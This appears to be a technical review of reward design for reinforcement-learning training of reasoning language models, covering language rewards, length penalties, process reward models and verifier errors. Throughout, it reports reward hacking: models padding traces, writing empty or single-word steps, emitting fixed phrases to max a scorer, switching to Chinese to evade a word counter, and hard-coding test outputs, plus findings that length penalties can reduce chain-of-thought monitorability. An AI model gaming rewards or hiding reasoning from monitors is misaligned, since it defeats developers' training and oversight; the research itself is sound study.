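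To curb R1-Zero's mixing of languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when training R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If 450 of the 500 words in a trace for an English problem are English, the trace gets a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the rest, for both reasoning problems and other requests. Switching languages for 50 words therefore lowers the total reward by only 0.1, far less than a wrong answer does. But R1's training used GRPO, so in groups where all the answers were right, differences in language could account for most of the update.

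DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, drifted between languages when trained without this reward but stayed in a consistent language when trained with it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that accuracy on AIME problems was comparable in the two runs, while accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower accuracy because people prefer traces they can read. One comparison on a small model can't show whether the reward had the same effect on R1's accuracy.

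### Gaming the form

Yeo and colleagues designed a length reward called the Cosine Reward. As in Kimi k1.5, short correct traces earn more than long correct ones. Short wrong traces lose more than long wrong ones, which is the opposite of k1.5 and is meant to encourage the model to think longer when it is about to fail. Traces that reach the maximum length receive a separate penalty. Below that length, the reward follows a smooth cosine curve.

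The reward stabilized trace length and training accuracy in a Llama model whose traces had been exceeding the limit, and it improved the model's benchmark scores. But when Yeo and colleagues rewarded long correct traces more than short correct ones, trace length increased sharply. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made traces longer. They interpret this as risk aversion, because a smaller reward for a correct answer means the model has to be surer of its answer before stopping is worthwhile.

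With enough training, the model learned to game the reward by repeating itself on hard questions. The longer traces reduced the penalty for a wrong answer without helping the model reach a right one. It also used "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. The problem was worst when accuracy was low, presumably because extra length increased the reward only for wrong answers.

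Yeo and colleagues responded with a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive tokens. It worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than the whole rollout. They also limited how far back the penalty spread, while letting the correctness reward reach the early steps of the trace. This requires an algorithm that can assign different credit to different tokens, such as the version of PPO they used. Standard GRPO can't do this. With the penalty, traces were shorter and benchmark scores were higher.

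The Kimi team's software detects repeated sequences while generating rollouts and stops those rollouts early, which saves compute. The team can also assign these rollouts an extra penalty.

Length penalties also have loopholes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which MacDermott and colleagues penalized the number of words in the trace, and the models learned to reason in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter may find very few. A language reward would have discouraged this, but if the reward is the share of words in the target language, a model can raise it by padding the trace. A trace with 50 foreign words out of 500 scores 0.90, and adding another 500 words in the target language raises the score to 0.95.

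### How far traces can shrink

Moderate shortening often causes little or no loss of accuracy. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports mathematics responses 33% shorter than those from standard reinforcement learning, with about the same performance. On logic problems, responses were 40% shorter and scores rose by 14%.

Larger cuts hurt most on hard problems. The table shows what happened when Yan and colleagues added their efficiency reward to the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

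| Benchmark | Tokens, correctness only | Tokens, with efficiency reward | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 6,100 | 3,360 | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23,360 | 13,130 | 50.9% | 44.0% |

Token use fell by about 45% on both, but accuracy fell more than four times as much on AIME. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, which scored 29.5% on AIME, the final model was still much more accurate and used fewer tokens.

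Kimi k1.5 shows the same pattern. Its short-trace version scored 94.6% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 96.2% for the full version, but 60.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5%. The short-trace version combines several of the shortening methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the length reward alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the form of the length penalty matters. The simplest form is truncation, which cuts a rollout off at a fixed length and gives it no reward unless it has already reached its answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that when truncation lowers accuracy, the simplicity of the penalty is not the cause. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, object to fixed penalties because they are hard to tune and don't adapt as the model improves. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* gives a bonus for staying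 within a target length, changes the target during training, and reports a better balance of accuracy and length than earlier methods. Training can also penalize length unintentionally. PPO usually penalizes drift from the reference model at every token, so longer responses can accumulate a larger penalty, which DeepSeek suggests may keep responses from getting longer.

Stable accuracy on mathematics can also hide losses on other tasks. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a collaborator trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a penalty that multiplies the reward for correct answers. The model's AIME accuracy held up, although the check used only one attempt per problem. They then asked the model to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained exactly one. The original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time, while the trained model was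 right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, the trained model had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found nothing. Telling it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so it had kept the skill but used it less often.

### Whether shorter traces reveal less

A shorter trace has less room for the information a monitor needs. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer traces are typically more monitorable. But a model trained to be brief might drop the padding and keep the important parts, so this correlation doesn't show how a length penalty affects monitorability. Later experiments with length penalties have had mixed results. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* reports that such training can hide what drives a model's answer.

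Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: the Kimi length reward, truncation, and L1, which states a target length in the prompt and penalizes any deviation from it. They used three targets for L1, which made 15 combinations of model and method.

They first measured faithfulness, meaning how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other language models made the predictions with and without the trace, and the score is the share of their error that the trace removes. For example, if the trace raises their accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. With the Kimi reward, Qwen3-4B's traces became 75% shorter and its score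 fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. But Qwen3-8B's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, even though its traces became 65% shorter.

In most of the combinations where the score fell, more than half of the loss came not from missing information but from the model's answers becoming less consistent, which no trace could make up for. In one test, a model answered whether patients had diabetes based on their records. Before training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with a medium L1 target, it also answered yes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

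Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues inserted a cue into the model's input and tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could detect when the cue had changed the answer. When the cue described the user's views, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

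The result was worse for medical exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the tightest L1 target, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Many of its traces still included the cue, but as confirmation of the model's own diagnosis. Qwen3-8B more often left the cue out. The size of the drop depended more on how far training had compressed a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B under the tightest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, yet it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

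*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports the opposite effect in a similar test. It considers cases where a hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and counts a trace as faithful only if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The more the length penalty had shortened a model's traces on mathematics, the more often its traces met this standard. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that faithfulness fell, but it counted any mention of the hint, even if the model then dismissed the hint. When Feron and his collaborator applied their stricter standard to that paper's models, faithfulness rose.

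The amount of compression probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who saw large losses only with their tightest target. Feron and his collaborator couldn't shorten traces much further without damaging the model's abilities, and they expect the trend to stop holding at some point. Only part of their gain can be explained by shorter traces being more faithful and the penalty making them more common. Among traces of equal length, the trained model's were still more faithful, and under the strongest penalty the shift toward shorter traces left about 59% of the improvement unexplained.

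## Scoring the steps of the reasoning

A program can measure a trace's length or identify its language, but it can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. A short, tidy trace written entirely in English can still contain the line "17 × 20 = 350". To reward sound reasoning, developers usually train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace.

Interest in these models goes back to two comparisons. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics with feedback on either final answers or individual steps. Both gave similar accuracy on final answers, but getting the steps right required step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems. They sampled many solutions to each problem and found that a scorer trained on step labels was better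 at picking out a correct one than a scorer trained on final answers. Picking a solution is easier than guiding reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to the scores and can learn to exploit their errors.

### Building a process reward model

Developers start by cutting the trace into steps. They can do this with simple rules, a strict output format or special tokens that mark where a step ends. Long, free-flowing traces have no obvious boundaries, so *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups a roughly fixed number of tokens into each step.

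Each step in the training data then needs a label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the two best-known sources of these labels. For PRM800K, the dataset behind the 2023 comparison, people judged whether each step was valid. Math-Shepherd, a later method, avoids human labelling by having a model continue the solution from each step and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer.

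Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used this second approach. They sampled 16 solutions per question and eight continuations from every step, which comes to 1,280 continuations per question if solutions average ten steps. They labelled a step correct if any of its eight continuations succeeded. This test is lenient because a step from which each continuation has only a 10% chance of success still has a 57% chance of passing.

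Human and continuation-based labels also measure different things. A person would mark "17 × 20 = 350" as wrong, but a continuation-based method would label it correct if the model corrected the error in one of its eight attempts. *PRInTS* (2025), which scores agents searching for information, instead labels a step by how much it changes the success rate, so a step that leaves an easy problem just as easy gets no credit.

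To train the scorer, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and replaced its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a score. They trained the new layer alone on PRM800K, and then the whole model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the usual training objective in terms of the first wrong step. If *q*ₜ is the scorer's probability that step *t* is correct and the first error is at step *j*, training maximizes

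log(1 − qⱼ) + Σ log qₜ, summed over the steps before j

If a scorer gives three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 as their probabilities of being correct, and the third is the first error, it assigns the true label a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.50. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is unclear what "correct" means once the reasoning depends on a mistake.

### Combining the scores

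Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 has four steps: split 24 into 20 + 4, compute 17 × 20 = 340, compute 17 × 4 = 68, and add them to get 408. The scorer estimates a 0.5 chance of success before the trace begins, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after the four steps. The table compares this trace with two padded ones. One repeats the last step three more times, and each repeat scores 0.9. The other repeats the third step three more times, with each repeat scoring 0.8, and then gets the addition wrong, which lowers the score to 0.1.

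| Combined score | Four steps | Padded, right answer | Padded, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Change from start to end | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

With the sum, every extra step with a positive score adds reward, so the padded wrong trace beats the concise right one. The average limits this, but padding still raises the reward if it scores above the average for the rest of the trace. The repeated steps don't affect the minimum or the total change. In the last row, each repetition earns its own score minus the previous step's score, which is zero.

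*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) links process rewards to potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. This guarantee holds only if each step's reward is the change in score, so it does not cover rewards that sum the scores themselves. The final score must also be fixed at the same value for every trace. Otherwise, the policy can gain by ending on a step whose score is too high.

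Gao and colleagues tested several of these choices by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. The table shows its accuracy on MATH.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + summed scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness + capped scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness + differences | 30.7% | 28.0% |
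| Correctness + capped differences | 31.4% | 28.2% |

When the step scores were summed, the model learned to write many short, empty steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. A correct answer had a weight of 5 in the reward, so six padding steps scored at 0.9 each were worth more than a correct answer. The figures in that row are from the first pass through the data, because accuracy fell further after that.

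Capping sets every score above a threshold to zero and turns every lower score into a penalty, so a good step adds nothing to the reward. In the difference method, Gao and colleagues subtract the next step's score from each step's score. These differences add up to the first step's score, so the total stays bounded however long the trace is. Both methods prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the correctness reward by less than one point in greedy accuracy.

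Cheng and colleagues used the minimum step score instead of the sum. Every reasoning step up to and including the lowest-scoring one is credited with that lowest score, and later steps get no credit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, process reward alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for correctness reward alone.

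Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. But about nine-tenths of the gain over the correctness reward came from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On AIME 2024, the combined reward did slightly worse than the correctness reward alone.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more resources and complicates the pipeline.

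DeepSeek did find such models useful for reranking a model's best responses and for guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its failure does not show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek reports no scores, so its account is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, though it comes from training at a much larger scale than the academic experiments.

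The Kimi team also used no process reward models, which fits its argument that a policy should be able to learn from errors it later corrects.

### How policies exploit a scorer

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support DeepSeek's point about reward hacking. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, their model learned to plan without solving anything, because planning steps scored well and attempted solutions often contained errors. Using the minimum score instead of the sum removed this incentive, but hacking still appeared at training step 270 of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with process reward alone. In such runs, the models learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer judges each step without seeing what follows, so it could not tell that the solution would end there.

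Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness in two public scorers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with GRPO, using only the process reward. With a Skywork scorer, reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen scorer, reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward was the lowest score given to any reasoning step, so padding an answer with extra steps could not raise it, but a single harmless sentence could still score highly because it contained no errors.

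To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. AIME problems were far too hard for this small policy, so the scorer had few correct solutions to reward. A stronger policy might have improved before it found the exploits. Still, at least when a program can check the final answer, these results count against the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that process rewards are harder to hack than rewards for the final answer.

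Many recipes therefore keep a correctness reward alongside the process reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that computes

reward = λ · (average step score) + (1 − λ) · correctness

If step scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is below one half, every correct rollout gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists among its hybrids, is stricter and gives process reward only when the code runs correctly.

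Training can fail even when the reward combines process scores with correctness. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward in one such run, the verifier began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct. The scorer also failed to detect them because its training data contained no such repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

### A scorer trained without labels

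Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the cost of labels by training a scorer on a language model's probabilities, without step labels or reference answers. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then measure the probability the model assigns to those signs. They do this for several solutions at once so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. They then train the scorer to find the error positions that make the signs most probable.

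They compared this scorer with one trained on PRM800K's human labels, starting both from the same 14-billion-parameter model. For reinforcement learning, they used Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Correctness reward | Scorer without labels | Scorer with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8%, before hacking |
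| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | Hacked too early to test |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%, before hacking | Hacked too early to test |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the human-labelled scorer failed within 50 iterations, while the unlabelled one lasted the whole run. Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why. Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to exploit their unlabelled scorer too.

When choosing the best of eight finished solutions, the two scorers had average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0%. Eight other scorers, trained with various kinds of labels, all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Accuracy at selecting solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well a scorer will perform in reinforcement learning, which helps explain how DeepSeek could find these models useful for selecting solutions but not for reinforcement learning.

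### Rewarding gains in the answer's probability

When a reference answer is available, the policy can score its own steps. VeriFree and JEPO use the probability of *y\** after the whole trace. Measuring that probability after every step gives a process reward without a separate scorer:

gain of step i = log π(y\* | x, z₁…zᵢ) − log π(y\* | x, z₁…zᵢ₋₁)

A step that raises the probability of *y\** from 0.1 to 0.4 gains log 4, or 1.39, and one that lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05 loses 0.69. Because the reward is the change in log probability, repeating a step should add almost nothing.

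Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to individual tokens in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*. Their method, CoT-Flow, treats reasoning as a flow from the question to the answer, with each token's gain as its velocity. Over a whole trace, the gains add up to log s(z) minus the log-probability of *y\** before any reasoning. That starting value is the same for every trace on a given problem, so subtracting the group average removes it. The total therefore ranks traces in the same order as JEPO's single-trace reward.

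The update is also coarser than the reward. Its main term gives every token in a trace the same advantage, as GRPO does. Another term gives more weight to later tokens in traces that score above the group average, but the weight depends on a token's position, not its measured gain.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained Qwen3 models on 5,000 mathematics problems. The paper's plots show a better balance of accuracy and length than GRPO or VeriFree, but it gives no table of these scores. Its most striking result, a rise from 40.8% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-4B, comes from changing how tokens are chosen at test time, without any training. That advantage also depended on a tight token limit. Averaged over AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, this decoding method scored 48.4% against 42.4% for ordinary decoding with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but 67.9% against 68.8% with a limit of 32,000.

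Other methods reward each step separately. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* places each step's gain at the end of that step, gives zero to steps that add nothing, and uses the gains to decide which steps to penalize for length. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search query by how much higher the log-probability of the right answer is with its results than with random documents. This comparison keeps the policy from earning credit just because having documents in the prompt makes the answer more likely.

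These rewards don't require step labels but, like the whole-trace versions, don't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A step that states the right answer without justification can get most of the credit.

### Rewarding the structure of an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores reasoning by the form of its argument. The method draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which a principle called a warrant links evidence to the claim it supports, and on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people monitor their own thinking. A small classifier labels each sentence with one or more of eight roles, including claim, evidence, warrant, backing and monitoring. Monitoring covers self-checks like "Wait, I need to be more careful".

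The score has two parts. State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved roles and combinations. Transition coherence counts the good moves from one sentence to the next, such as from a warrant to a claim, subtracts the bad ones, such as one self-check following another, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The final score is

TRACE = 0.7 · (state validity) + 0.3 · (transition coherence)

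For example, a trace that states a theorem and then draws a conclusion scores 1 on both parts. Inserting two self-checks between these sentences lowers both parts and the total to 0.5, because only half the sentences then have an approved role and the one good move cancels the one bad move.

Kim and Yang trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on GSM8K. The reward was the sum of 2 points for a correct answer, the TRACE score, and a bonus of up to 1 point for writing more sentences. They also tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

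| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correctness + length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Correctness + length + TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The gain over the comparison run is 6.8 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Both runs rewarded longer traces, so length alone should not explain the gain. But the paper doesn't include a run rewarded only for correctness, and results from one small model trained mostly on easy problems are limited evidence.

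The reward also depended on the correctness term. With TRACE alone, traces collapsed to a single claim and a little evidence. With TRACE and the length bonus, the model wrote well-structured arguments that were factually irrelevant. Kim and Yang acknowledge that their score measures the form of an argument and not its truth. They report a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE scores and accuracy, but this compares averages across models and benchmarks. They chose the lists of good and bad moves to maximize that correlation, which probably inflates it.

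*FaithMed* (2026) scores medical reasoning against written criteria for asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. It compares each step only with steps taken in a similar situation, so a search query is not compared with a final diagnosis.

### Credit, lucky answers and detours

The main argument for process reward is that it can credit the right step. In the earlier multiplication example, answer-only reward made two correct multiplications less likely because of one wrong addition. A good scorer would make only the addition less likely. The best evidence that this helps is that Cheng and colleagues' runs with process reward needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with correctness reward to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

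Faster learning doesn't necessarily produce a better final policy. A perfect scorer that credited each step with the change in the chance of success would act as an exact value function, which reduces the noise in the updates but doesn't change their average. This may be why final accuracy often improves by only a point or two. In cases with larger gains, such as Gadetsky and colleagues' result on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scorer came from a much larger model than the policy and may have passed on some of that model's knowledge.

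Process reward should also reduce lucky answers, since a scorer can mark down a trace whose errors cancel. The 2022 comparison, which checked the reasoning as well as the answers, supports this. The newer experiments mostly measure final-answer accuracy, which counts a lucky answer as a success, so they can't show whether training made the reasoning more reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can instead learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable, which is close to what Tiwari and colleagues observed.

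Scoring methods differ in how they treat useful detours. If a trace makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, the minimum rule penalizes every step up to the mistake and gives the recovery no credit. Labels based on continuations penalize a repairable mistake less, because the model still has a good chance of success after it. TRACE scores a self-check favorably if it leads to a claim or new evidence, but penalizes several in a row. On GSM8K, where most problems take only a few steps, discouraging repeated checks may do little harm. Kim and Yang did not report reinforcement learning results on harder problems such as AIME, where long stretches of checking are more common.

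## Reward hacking when only the answer is scored

A learned step scorer gives the policy something new to exploit, so many developers score only the answer, which a program can often check. But then any trace that ends in an answer the verifier accepts earns the same reward, whether it contains a derivation, a guess or a plan to fool the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

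On average, the update still favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning reaches accepted answers more often. The earlier example with two traces showed this for one problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove it for GRPO with large groups. Suppose a share *p* of the traces is sound, sound traces lead to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound ones do so with probability β. The average advantages are

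sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything depends on the sign of α − β. If honest work satisfies the verifier 60% of the time and a shortcut satisfies it 95% of the time, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

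Training also favors sound reasoning less once traces with sound and flawed reasoning both nearly always reach the correct answer, because most groups then contain only correct answers. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training on Qwen2.5-32B, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time. According to an 8-billion-parameter model that checked the traces, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout the run, but a substantial fraction still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

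Undeserved reward can come from a lucky guess, a verifier's mistake or an exploited test or grader.

| Source of the reward | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Correct | After a muddled derivation, the policy picks the right option on a multiple-choice question |
| Verifier's mistake | Wrong | A program crashes on empty lists, but no test contains an empty list |
| Exploited test or grader | Wrong or missing | A program recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs |

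A verifier's mistake turns into an exploit when the policy can trigger it often enough for the reward to strengthen the habit.

### Lucky guesses

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with answer-only reward and examined correct answers that followed unsound reasoning. They found six recurring patterns. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is testing a few values of *n* and declaring a rule true for all of them. In a third, the "Miracle Step", the right expression appears after confused or invalid steps, with no derivation.

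To find out where Miracle Steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. Guessing can't easily explain this, since answers to AIME problems range from 0 to 999. The researchers think the model probably remembered some answers from pretraining, but their evidence is only a correlation.

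Much of a model's apparent ability can come from unsound solutions. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, this model reached a correct answer through sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems. The figure was 31 percentage points higher when only the answer had to be correct. Mang and colleagues also gave larger models 32 problems that the small model had solved only through unsound reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the problems were chosen for being prone to unsound solutions.

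The same distinction affects the dispute over pass@k. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts, although the base model caught up when only answers counted. On the Minerva benchmark, training did not improve results by either measure.

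Process rewards are one remedy. In Mang and colleagues' experiments, scoring traces against a rubric cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a trace-validity score of 0.60 for a small model trained mostly on process reward, compared with 0.40 for answer-only reward.

*Kimi k1.5* filters out multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, along with any question whose answer a model guessed within eight attempts without reasoning.

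The eight-guess filter removes a question 90% of the time if each guess has a 25% chance of being right, but only 15% of the time if the chance is 2%. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the questions that are easiest to guess, and the team found that eight attempts removed most of the easily hacked ones. It can't identify a question that is hard to guess but allows two errors to cancel.

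### Verifier mistakes

Rule-based programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, while language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based program wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. Rule-based programs can also accept wrong answers. One allowed answers to be off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

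The Kimi team needed a verifier that could recognize, for example, that *a*² − 4 and (*a* + 2)(*a* − 2) are the same answer. *Kimi k1.5* compares two models, each fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, that read the question, the reference answer and the response. One outputs only a score, while the other reasons step by step before judging the response. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%, so the team used the second in training. These figures don't separate wrongly accepted answers from wrongly rejected ones, and an error matters more if the policy can exploit it.

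For programming problems without tests, the Kimi k1.5 team had the model write test generators. The team kept a test if at least seven of ten known correct programs gave the same output, and kept a problem if at least nine of ten passed all the remaining tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set. The check used only programs that were supposed to be correct, so it helps remove faulty tests but doesn't measure how many wrong programs the tests would accept.

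Random mistakes do limited damage. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, independently of anything else about the response, the average reward is *a* for wrong answers and 1 − *b* for correct ones. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any constant, so the mistakes only multiply the learning signal by J, which is 0.7 when *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped.

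That result should be treated with caution. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still positive. In another experiment, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the benchmark's problems. Good scores from Qwen models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that training can tolerate a bad verifier.

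Real grading mistakes are usually not random, since a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. One group of models trained on the original tests, and another trained on about 100 extra tests per problem, with everything else the same. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

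Of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests, 8.82% failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so these programs received all the positive advantage.

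The weaker tests raised training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, so the models were being rewarded for existing errors rather than learning to exploit the tests. One reason may be that right and wrong programs in the same group get the same advantage when both pass, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

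Zhang could also predict which problems would produce these mistakes. Before training, the base model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. A developer could use this check to decide which tests to repair first.

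### Exploited tests and graders

A policy tends to learn an exploit if it samples the exploit occasionally and the exploit's success rate is higher than the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy earns 0.8 on average, and the verifier always accepts a low-effort response that is always wrong. That response has an advantage of about +0.2, so training makes it more common. If the verifier accepts it only half the time, its advantage is −0.3 and training makes it rarer. But on harder problems, where the average reward is 0.2, a response accepted half the time has an advantage of +0.3, so training makes it more common.

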